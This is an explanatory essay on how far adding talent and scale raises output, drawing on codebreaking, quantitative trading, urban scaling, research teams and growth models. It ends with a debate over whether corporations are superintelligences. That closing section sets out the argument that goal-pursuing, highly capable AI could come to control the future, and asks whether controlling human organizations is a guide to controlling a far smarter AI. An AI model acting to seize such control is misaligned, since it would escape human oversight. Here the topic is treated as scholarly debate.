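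The codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report. Machines called bombes, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, then searched for settings that could have turned the phrase into the intercepted letters. The operator of an army Enigma machine chose three of five wheels and put them in order, which gave 60 arrangements (5 × 4 × 3), each with 17,576 starting positions. Bombes could test different arrangements without communicating. If one arrangement took 15 minutes, a single bombe would need 15 hours to test them all, and sixty bombes would need 15 minutes.

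Staff could easily check proposed settings by typing the message into a copy of the cipher machine and seeing whether German came out, so nobody had to trust an expert's opinion. Once they had the right settings, they could read the other messages on the same network that day. Separate groups then translated, indexed and interpreted them. By early 1945, Bletchley Park and its outstations employed about 9,000 people, most of them women, and many did routine work that they could learn quickly.

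Extra staff didn't solve every problem. In February 1942, German submarines in the Atlantic began using a fourth wheel in their Enigma machines, and the codebreakers could read almost none of their messages for ten months. They regained access after British sailors took codebooks from a sinking submarine. Good intelligence also didn't always change the result of a battle. In 1941 the British commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German airborne invasion and still lost the island.

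Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the writing of the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that estimate, but decrypted messages clearly helped Britain route convoys around submarines and find enemy supply ships.

The public learned little about this success until 1974. Agencies keep their successes secret so that their methods will go on working, while a surprise attack is public at once and often leads to an inquiry. A warning that prevents an attack can also look like a false alarm. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence have generalized from a handful of cases. Nobody can check this, because the agencies don't systematically score their own estimates.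 Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people inside the agencies resist such scoring and prefer to have colleagues review the reasoning.

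## Quantitative trading firms and the limits on their profits

Quantitative trading firms use mathematical models to look for small, repeated patterns in prices, and computers to trade on them. They find out every day how much money their forecasts made, whereas intelligence agencies rarely score their own. The firms hire very able mathematicians and programmers, and their profits can pay for more staff, more computers and larger bets. If talented staff could keep increasing a firm's profits without limit by reinvesting them, we would expect to see it here.

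### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund has the best long record. Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, started the fund in 1988. Up to 2018 it returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after. The fees are 4% of assets plus 36% to 44% of profits, according to Institutional Investor. The whole firm has only about 300 employees, 90 of whom have PhDs in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields.

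Medallion makes a very large number of trades with a very small advantage on each. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the journalist Gregory Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time. If the bets were independent and each won or lost $1, the average gain would be 1.5 cents per bet. The chance of being behind would be about 7% after 10,000 bets and about one in a million after 100,000.

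In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell (2020) found no explanation for the fund's performance that fits the theory of efficient markets, in which prices already reflect what people know. He calculated that $100 invested in 1988 and left to compound would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018, but nobody could have earned that sum, because the fund didn't reinvest most of its profits. Guo and Liu (2024) point out in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* that the fund's original $20 million would have compounded to $78 trillion at its rates of return, whereas its total profit was about $104 billion. The averages in this table come from their yearly figures before fees.

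| Years | Fund size | Average yearly return | Average yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | 53% | $0.5 billion |
| 2002–2009 | about $5.2 billion | 81% | $4.2 billion |
| 2010–2018 | $9.5 to $10 billion | 72% | $7.1 billion |

Medallion's returns barely fell as the fund grew, perhaps because its managers limited its size before further growth could reduce them. They closed it to new outside investors in 1993, had returned the remaining outsiders' money by 2005, and then kept paying out profits to the employees who own it. Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies* attributes the cap of about $10 billion to the risk that a larger fund would move prices. The owners would gain more than anyone from a larger fund that earned 70% a year, so their decision to cap it is good evidence that they didn't think such a fund was possible.

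Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the three outside funds lost 19%, 32% and 31%, according to BNN Bloomberg. The largest, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, shrank from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion in late 2025. It has done better recently, gaining 12.3% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, but that is still far below Medallion's returns.

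Zuckerman attributes the gap to strategy. Medallion holds its positions briefly, while the other funds look for patterns that take longer to play out. The comparison is useful because the same firm earns extraordinary returns on $10 billion of fast trading and ordinary returns on larger sums invested more slowly. The employees also have a reason to keep the best ideas for their own fund, though Zuckerman says he has seen no evidence of wrongdoing.

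### How a large order uses up its own advantage

A trader who buys a stock pushes up its price, and so pays more for each further share. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured this effect with eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. For large orders in all heavily traded stocks, they found that

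price impact = c × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's usual daily trading volume, σ is how much its price typically moves in a day, and c averages about 0.84. An order four times as large therefore moves the price twice as far.

For example, a trader might correctly predict that a stock with $1 billion of daily trading and a typical daily move of 2% will rise by 0.5%. Her buying pushes up the price as she goes, so on average she pays two thirds of the final price impact. The table excludes the cost of selling the stock later.

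| Amount bought | Average cost of price impact | Advantage left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.04% | 0.46% | $4,600 |
| $10 million | 0.11% | 0.39% | $39,000 |
| $50 million | 0.25% | 0.25% | $125,000 |
| $89 million | 0.33% | 0.17% | $148,000 |
| $200 million | 0.50% | 0 | about 0 |
| $400 million | 0.71% | −0.21% | −$830,000 |

She should stop at $89 million, when her own buying has pushed the price up to her forecast. More money wouldn't increase her profit beyond that point, but a better forecast would. If she had found a stock that was going to rise by 1%, she could have bought four times as much and made eight times the profit. In this model, profit grows with the cube of the trader's advantage, but that advantage can't exceed the error in the market price, however clever the trader is.

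A trader can sometimes profit from moving a price if she holds a larger bet elsewhere that depends on it. Laws against market manipulation restrict this. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a stock index to profit on options. The regulator temporarily barred the firm from trading and seized about $570 million. Jane Street denied the accusation.

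Price impact also explains why a fund like Medallion doesn't end up owning the stock market. Its owners have to invest their profits outside the fund, where they earn roughly what other investors earn. If they invested $7 billion every year at 7%, they would have about $660 billion after 30 years, which is only 1.3% of the value of the American stock market at the end of 2020.

### Competition for skill and information

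Most investment managers don't close their funds to outsiders, and investors respond to good results by sending them more money. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that this can hide a manager's skill. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% on a small fund, but each additional $1 billion lowers that figure by half a percentage point. If she charges a 1% fee, investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $8 billion. It then beats the market by 1%, all of which goes to her fee. A less skilled manager who starts at 3% and charges the same fee ends up with $4 billion. Investors in both funds get the market return, and the first manager's greater skill shows only in her collecting $80 million in fees instead of $40 million.

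The manager could earn more by charging 2.5%. Her fund would then stop growing at $5 billion, and she would earn $125 million. Medallion's high fees and fixed size follow the same logic. Its employees are both its managers and its investors, so they keep all the profits.

Berk and Green's theory depends on returns falling as a fund grows, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2015 Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found clear evidence that mutual funds do worse as the industry grows, but no statistically significant effect of a fund's own size. Competition for the same mispriced stocks may reduce a fund's returns more than the effect of its own orders on prices does.

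Competition can't remove all the profit, however. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) argued that if prices reflected all available information, nobody would pay to collect it, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Prices therefore have to stay just inaccurate enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

For example, suppose that research costs each firm $100 million a year. The first firm would make $500 million a year from trading, and each additional firm lowers every firm's trading revenue by $10 million. Firms keep entering until there are 41, each of which just covers its costs. If AI halves the cost of research for all of them, five more firms enter, prices become more accurate, and each firm again just covers its costs. If only one firm has the AI, it makes $50 million more than its rivals,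 so a trading firm gains much more from an advantage over its rivals than from an improvement they all share.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Borrowing lets a fund earn more from a small advantage, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous. The bond trader John Meriwether opened Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. His partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who later shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for work on pricing options, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

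LTCM mostly bet that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. New American government bonds, for instance, are easier to sell than slightly older ones and so cost a little more. The fund bought the older bonds and bet against the new ones. The price gaps were tiny, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. Its investors nearly tripled their money in four years. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to them because it had more money than it could put into good trades.

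In early 1998 the fund had about $4.7 billion of its own and about $125 billion in borrowed money, so a 3.6% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped it out. It also held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) on assets worth more than $1 trillion. That August, Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors worldwide wanted the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, and the gaps that LTCM expected to close grew wider instead. The fund lost 44% of its value in August and kept losing money in September. On September 23 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main lenders, and 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They later got their money back and closed it.

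LTCM had spread its bets across many countries and types of asset, but they all lost money together. Spreading money over many bets helps much less when their losses are correlated, just as averaging many forecasts helps much less when their errors are correlated. The data in the fund's models came mostly from calmer times, when correlations were lower.

Imitation probably worsened the losses of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 2003 that other traders had copied LTCM's successful positions, so that many firms held much the same portfolio without planning to. When some had to sell, prices moved against the others, which then had to sell too. Many of the price gaps LTCM had bet on eventually closed, but by then it had run out of money. Better analysts might have borrowed less, but traders can know what an asset is worth without knowing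 how long others will have to keep selling it.

### Trading firms in 2025 and 2026

Today's largest trading firms earn far more than LTCM ever did. Jane Street and Citadel Securities are mainly market makers, which are always ready to buy and sell and earn a small margin on each trade. Their income depends largely on how much other people trade. In the first quarter of 2025, Jane Street had net trading revenue (before pay and most other costs) of $7.2 billion and Citadel Securities had $3.4 billion. A year later, Jane Street's quarterly figure was a record $16.1 billion, ahead of Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on Reuters. Hudson River's trading revenue reached $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), so the revenue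 was spread across several firms.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. It had been moving beyond market making into longer-term bets that tie up more capital (金融界, *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？*, 2026). Part of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund had used borrowed money to buy AI-related stocks. In the second quarter it raised its holdings in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk to about $11 billion. In July, Micron's shares fell by 29% and SanDisk's by 47%.

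Lenders demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of his public stocks to Citadel, a hedge fund whose founder, Ken Griffin, also founded Citadel Securities. Aschenbrenner had said in an interview two years earlier that the first priority when betting on AI was to avoid ruinous losses. Citadel paid about 10% below the market price. Its main fund had gained only 0.45% in July before the deal and ended the month up 5.9%.

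Jane Street also lost money on Asian stocks that had nothing to do with AI. 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, citing Reuters, quotes a company memo that attributes much of the July loss to the same trades that had done so well in the second quarter. This resembles LTCM's problem with correlated positions, but Jane Street had earned enough elsewhere to absorb the loss. Its net trading revenue over the previous year, including July, was more than $40 billion.

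Firms can also grow by adding teams instead of making each bet larger. The hedge fund Millennium manages about $97 billion and has more than 6,800 employees. Most of its traders work in small, separate teams with their own strategies, so in some ways it is more like hundreds of small firms with a shared budget and risk department than one very large mind.

There is little evidence on how much AI adds to trading profits, because firms with a successful method have good reason to hide it. Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, runs a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, compared with 19.6% for a broad quantitative fund at Bridgewater's rival AQR. One year of returns is weak evidence about either fund, and the two may have taken very different risks.

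Academic studies find that AI can predict prices, but that trading costs and competition limit the profits. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), found that machine-learning strategies earn much of their profit on stocks that are expensive or difficult to trade. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that language models could predict how stocks would react to news headlines. They also found that trading on these predictions became less profitable as more people adopted such models, which is what Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts. If many traders use copies of the same model, they may also make the same mistakes, just as LTCM and its imitators held the same positions.

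### Limits of intelligence, or of the game

One reading of this record is that intelligence itself runs into a hard limit. Some of the world's best mathematicians, with excellent data, were right only slightly more than half the time, and they did no better than ordinary investors when they predicted further ahead. Many price movements depend on events that nobody can foresee, however many researchers or computers a firm adds. LTCM's collapse shows how much talented people can lose when they underestimate this unpredictability.

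The other reading is that the limit on profits is specific to trading. A trading firm can earn only what others lose through mistakes or pay to trade immediately. Its rivals also remove every pattern they find, so Mercer's 50.75% measures what was still predictable after they had traded, not how much of the market a very intelligent trader could predict without competitors. Jane Street's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year, more likely because the market offered more to win than because its staff had become twice as intelligent.

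The second reading fits Medallion better. Its returns stayed high until its owners capped its size, as we would expect if they ran short of opportunities rather than ability. The first reading has more support for long-term forecasts, since Renaissance's outside funds had plenty of room to trade and still earned unremarkable returns. Neither reading explains everything. We can't tell from the record how much more a far more intelligent trader could earn, because no firm has ever been far ahead of all the others in every market.

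The cap on trading profits is a poor guide to other kinds of work, because trading on a mispriced stock eliminates the mispricing. A company that finds an effective drug can sell it to millions of people without making it less effective.

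## Cities, research teams and the rate of innovation

An idea, like the formula for a drug, doesn't wear out with use, so groups that produce ideas might keep gaining from growth well beyond the size at which a trading firm runs out of opportunities. The best-known evidence comes from cities.

### What a larger city produces

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues collected statistics on hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They drew each city's boundary around the area from which people commute, and estimated the scaling exponent β, with N as the city's population.

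| Quantity | Country | β | Total after population doubles | Change per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States | 1.27 | 2.4 times | +21% |
| Serious crimes | United States | 1.16 | 2.2 times | +12% |
| Total wages | United States | 1.12 | 2.2 times | +9% |
| Employment | United States | 1.01 | 2.0 times | +1% |
| Road surface | Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times | −11% |
| Gasoline stations | United States | 0.77 | 1.7 times | −15% |

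For wealth and innovation, β mostly lay between 1.1 and 1.3. If β is 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2.2 (2^1.15), which is 11% more per head. The 15% often given in popular accounts comes from misreading the 0.15 in the exponent as a percentage.

Crime and new AIDS cases also rise faster than population. Whatever makes large cities productive therefore doesn't seem to be specific to thinking.

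### Why contacts might grow faster than population

In *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, Bettencourt (2013) proposes that all these quantities depend on how often people meet. If each contact is worth the same on average, a city's output is proportional to its population times the number of contacts per person. That number depends on how densely people fill the space where they meet.

Crossing a city costs an amount proportional to its width, which is the square root of its land area A. The theory assumes that the value of a person's contacts, proportional to N/A, just covers this cost. Then A^(3/2) is proportional to N, so A grows as N^(2/3). Streets have to connect each person to the next, and neighbors are on average √(A/N) apart, so the area of the street network grows as N × √(A/N), which works out at N^(5/6). People meet in this shared space, and therefore

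output ∝ N × N / N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

The predicted exponents are about 1.17 for output and 0.83 for infrastructure. In American data, they are 1.13 for output and 0.85 for roads. In a city ten times as large, each person would have about 47% more contacts. The energy spent on moving people and goods also grows as N^(7/6), where N is population, so the ratio of output to this energy is the same in cities of every size.

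This is the opposite of the crowded software team, whose output falls because everybody has to talk to everybody else. People in a city can ignore nearly all their neighbors and keep only the contacts they find useful. But the theory assumes that contacts are worth as much in a large city as in a small one, which is close to assuming its conclusion.

### How well the pattern holds up

The formula fits city totals almost perfectly, but Shalizi (2011) showed in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* that this is nearly automatic, because larger cities contain more workers. Across 366 American metropolitan areas, population explains 96% of the variation in total output (on a logarithmic scale), and it would still explain 94% if output per head were unrelated to size. Population explains only 24% of the variation in output per head. Predicting a city's output per head from its population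 typically gives an error of 26%, compared with 30% from guessing the same figure for every city.

The exponent may still be right. Shalizi's own estimate is 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.15. But other curves fit the data just as well, including one on which output per head levels off in the largest cities, so we can't use the data to predict output per head in a city much larger than any that exists.

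Shalizi also found that city size stops mattering after he controls for the importance of information technology, finance, professional services and company management. He thinks that cities specialize within a national economy, and that the most specialized services settle in the largest cities because they need the most customers. If a large population makes these industries possible, controlling for them removes part of the effect of size, which is similar to the problem with the Japanese firms and their business partners. Shalizi answers that adding people to a city wouldn't automatically change its industries.

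The usual way of fitting the curve also gives a village as much weight as a metropolis. In Brazil, half the population lives in just 201 of the 5,565 municipalities, so the fit mainly describes small municipalities. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, applied five statistical models to 15 datasets. They concluded that four quantities grew faster than population, four in proportion to it and three more slowly. The results for the other four were inconclusive. American output grew faster than population, with a β between 1.11 and 1.14 in every model. For cinema attendance in Europe, β ranged from 1.00 to 1.46 depending on the model. These conclusions are provisional because nearly all the models fitted the data poorly.

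Where researchers draw a city's boundary can also matter. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. Income grew roughly in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries. Patents grew faster than population when they included every town of more than 10,000 people, but not clearly so when they raised the minimum to 50,000. The places with the most patents for their size were university and business towns such as Cambridge. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London serves the whole country, so its benefits don't stay inside any boundary. The American result looks sound, but it doesn't hold in every country.

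### Able people move to large cities

Even where β is above 1, the people in large cities may have been more productive to begin with. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, tested this on 1.29 million employed men in 73 Swedish labor markets, using population registers linked to the cognitive tests that men took for military service. Total wages grew with an exponent of 1.082, partly because more men had jobs in the larger places.

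When Keuschnigg and colleagues compared men with similar education, experience, test scores and types of job, wages per worker grew with an exponent of 0.028, about a third of the original excess of 0.082. They also followed men who moved to larger labor markets and estimated what each would have earned had he stayed. The movers' gains implied an exponent of 0.050, or 61% of the excess. The first estimate is probably too low, because comparing similar men can remove the benefits of mixing skilled people, and the second is probably too high, because the men who stood to gain most were the most likely to move.

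So about half of the wage advantage seems to come from living in a large city, and the other half from who lives there. Counting only the first half, doubling a city's population would raise wages per head by about 3%. These gains also go disproportionately to a few people. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, which uses data from Sweden, Russia and the United States, finds that each city's top performers account for 36% to 80% of the faster-than-proportional growth. Open-source projects depended similarly on their top contributors.

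### Why one city doesn't absorb the rest

A comparison of many cities at one date may not describe what happens when any of them grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found that the built-up area of individual cities grew roughly in proportion to their populations. But when they compared 19 cities with one another, they got an exponent (β) of 0.5 to 0.7, because some cities are denser than others. For American wages, the comparison between cities gives 1.13, while the average city's history since 1969 gives 4 to 5. The higher figure isn't a better estimate of the effect of size, because national wage growth probably accounts for much of it.

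In *Scaling trajectories of cities*, Keuschnigg (2019) tracked wages per head in Swedish labor markets from 1990 to 2012. Wages grew faster than population over time, but this pattern was highly robust only in the dominant cities.

Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) calculated that if β is above 1 and cities use their extra output to grow, they grow faster and faster, and the equation gives an infinite population in a finite time. They expected a city to run short of resources first, unless major innovations arrived ever more quickly. Actual city growth appears much less explosive. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images since 1975 and American census records since 1850 to show that large cities grow faster than smaller ones when a country begins to urbanize, and that cities of all sizes later grow at similar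 rates.

Rent and commuting costs can explain this even if output per head never stops rising. *Superlinear cities, finite limits (2026)* reports that average rents and commuting distances in 102 Australian urban areas rise faster with population than average incomes do. Suppose people in a city of one million each earn $50,000 and spend $15,000 on rent and commuting. If income per head grows with population N as N^0.1 and these costs grow as N^0.25, people have the most left over in a city of about seven million, because in larger cities the added costs exceed the added income.

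### Companies compared with cities

The physicist Geoffrey West, who worked on the 2007 study, argues that companies lack the cities' advantage. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2011 talk, he and his colleagues studied 22,000 companies and found exponents of about 4/5 for net income and many other measures. He concluded that companies eventually die, as animals do, because their innovation can't keep up with rising maintenance costs. One reason he gave was that "Cities tolerate crazy people", while companies don't. In a later talk, which the foundation summarized in 2017, he added that successful new companies start out full of ideas but increasingly concentrate on what already works.

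Some of the evidence supports him. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), West, Zhang, Kempes and colleagues examined 31,553 companies listed in the United States and 3,160 in China. Among profitable companies, net income grew as assets to the power 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China. A company with ten times the assets therefore made only about seven times the profit, so its own earnings could fund only slower growth.

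This is a return on assets, though, and is only weak evidence of the returns to adding people. If headcount grew as assets to the power 0.8, profit per employee would rise slightly with size. The comparison with cities is also uneven, because profit is measured after a company's costs, while urban wages are measured before rent.

The claim that companies must die is weaker still. An animal stops growing when maintenance uses up all its energy, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a maximum size for companies. Their theory predicts that growth slows without stopping. If companies wore out, we would expect old ones to disappear more often than young ones. Daepp and colleagues, including West and Bettencourt, found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age.

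Companies and cities also disappear in different senses. A company counts as dead when another buys it, but nobody said that three cities had died when Buda, Óbuda and Pest merged in 1873. Cities can decline badly too. Detroit has lost about two thirds of its population since 1950. West may be right that companies become less inventive as they grow, but large firms' lower number of patents per research dollar is poor evidence for it, since a large firm can profit from projects that a small one would have to reject.

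### Large and small research teams

Science allows a more direct comparison, because papers list their authors. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They asked whether later work builds on a paper alone or also goes back to the paper's own sources. Their measure is

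disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary scores close to 1, and one that adds to a continuing line of work scores below 0.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to 50, by 70 percentiles for the typical paper, 30 for the typical patent and 50 for the typical software project. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared work by the same person in teams of different sizes. Small teams drew more on older and less popular ideas, and their successes took longer to gain attention.

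The discovery of the Higgs boson shows why science needs both small and large teams. The theory came from 1964 papers with one to three authors each. Confirming it in 2012 took two teams of about 3,000 scientists each, and no small team could have done that work.

Critics doubt that the measure captures disruption. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli point out that the more references a paper lists, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its content. After they adjusted for this and other factors, the effect of team size was very small, and it turned positive in teams of eight or more. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that if a database is missing a paper's references, b and c are both zero and the paper gets a perfect score of 1.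 They showed that such errors explain much of an apparent decline in disruption over time. The errors could also inflate small teams' scores if their papers are more often missing references.

Small and large teams plausibly do different kinds of work, but how much their work differs is now quite uncertain. Even the original result is only about the kind of work teams do, so it doesn't show that fifty people produce less in one team than in ten teams of five.

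### More researchers for the same progress

The world has far more researchers than it had fifty years ago, but progress in many fields hasn't sped up to match. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures this for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Output per researcher, measured as percentage growth, therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

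They also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

These figures depend on counting progress in percentages. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from one billion to two billion. The number of transistors added per researcher rose sharply. Percentages are the natural choice for explaining economic growth, but these figures don't show that researchers have become worse at their jobs.

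The figures also don't show what would happen if a field suddenly hired more people. Progress per researcher may have fallen because too many people were working at once, or because the easy discoveries came first, in which case it would also have fallen with a small workforce, but later.

### The parallelization parameter

Growth models, following Jones's work in the 1990s, separate these two explanations:

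growth rate of knowledge = constant × L^λ × A^(−d)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of knowledge, and d measures how much harder discoveries become as knowledge accumulates. The parallelization parameter λ is the exponent that relates the number of researchers to the rate of progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

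Duplication is one reason to expect λ to be below 1. Suppose that a field has 100 promising projects and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover 9.6 different projects on average, and 100 researchers will cover only 63. The local value of λ is 0.95 with ten researchers and 0.58 with 100. Researchers would overlap less if they talked to one another, but competitors often keep their plans secret. λ also falls if new recruits are less able than existing researchers.

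Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum's 1993 study of patents and research spending gives values from 0.1 to 0.6. Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves combined the results of many studies in 2020 and found an average of about 0.2. Bloom and his coauthors used 1 in their main calculations. With ten times as many researchers, progress would be 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2, four times as fast if it is 0.6, and ten times as fast if it is 1. This makes forecasts of what AI researchers could achieve uncertain too.

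Better patent data would only partly help. Patents differ greatly in value, and firms hire more researchers when they see good opportunities, which makes the extra researchers look more productive than they are. Long-run growth data can't settle the question either, because λ and d can offset each other. If the number of researchers has grown by 4% a year and knowledge by a steady 1%, a λ of 1 with a d of 4 fits exactly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a d of 2.

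If the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, knowledge would at first grow by 10% a year in the version with a λ of 1 and by 3.2% in the version with a λ of 0.5. In both versions, knowledge would eventually reach about 1.8 times the level it would have had without the jump, but it would take much longer to get there with a λ of 0.5.

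## The argument that corporations are already superintelligences

Companies, cities and research fields can do things that no individual could. Some writers conclude that large corporations are already superintelligent. They disagree about whether this should make people less worried about AI or more worried about corporations.

### Corporations as a reason for calm

In *AI risk again*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that large organizations are "in effect 'super-intelligences'" compared with individuals, and that their leaders use their positions to enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Hanson treats the amount they take as a rough measure of how badly people control organizations, and thinks competition keeps that amount tolerable. He expects people would do well even if AI took two to four times as much, because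 the economy might double every few months.

Suppose that leaders now take 5% of an organization's income and that AI would take 20%. Everyone else's share would fall from 95% to 80%. In an economy that doubled every four months, about one month of growth would make up the difference.

The argument assumes that no single AI system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson considers such a system possible but very unlikely, since nearly all innovations have been small compared with the world economy, and the system would also have to solve enormous coordination problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that keeping groups of humans under control is a poor guide to controlling something far more intelligent than any of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson answers a related worry by pointing out that economists' research on principals and agents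 doesn't find that smarter agents cause worse problems. But the agents in that research are people, so it can't show what would happen if the gap in ability were much larger.

Grace tests the logic of the case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument. The argument then becomes that corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they are more capable than any individual, so they should end up controlling the future. Hardly anyone believes that conclusion, so the original argument must be missing a step. A defender could answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such answers may work, but says the argument about AI then has to include them and show that AI is different. She still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

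### Corporations as the real danger

Two science fiction writers use the same comparison to criticize corporations. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever a company makes, it needs revenue to survive, so it pursues revenue even where this harms people. Stross credits regulation with making cars much safer, but regulators often come from the industries they supervise, and they can be slow. Uber was eight years old by the time Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

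Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its task is to pick strawberries. Chiang thinks corporations, like this AI, lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He was more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent AI. In a 2023 essay quoted in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he described the doomsday scenario as "A.I.-supercharged corporations" destroying the environment and the working class.

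The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to Chiang's 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees that corporations and AI may both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring everything else people value. But he argues that this likeness is no evidence that AI is safe, just as the existence of stars doesn't prove that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Alexander is right about the logic, because Chiang's comparison can support stricter regulation of companies but can't show that AI is the smaller danger. If anything, it is a reason to worry about the AI such companies build.

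### Three kinds of superintelligence

Whether corporations count as superintelligent depends on which of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence we mean. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice, much as humans can do things other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks they can divide among themselves.

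Of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but they do not far outperform every existing system, as his definition requires. People who call corporations superintelligent usually mean only that they outperform an individual.

Corporations have neither speed superintelligence nor quality superintelligence. AISafety.info gives an example for each: no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. The second example is a plausible guess.

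Bostrom adds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A corporation may therefore build an AI that is much faster and smarter than its own staff, so we can't infer the limits of what corporations can make from their own limits.

### Arbital's reply

The most detailed reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. It argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

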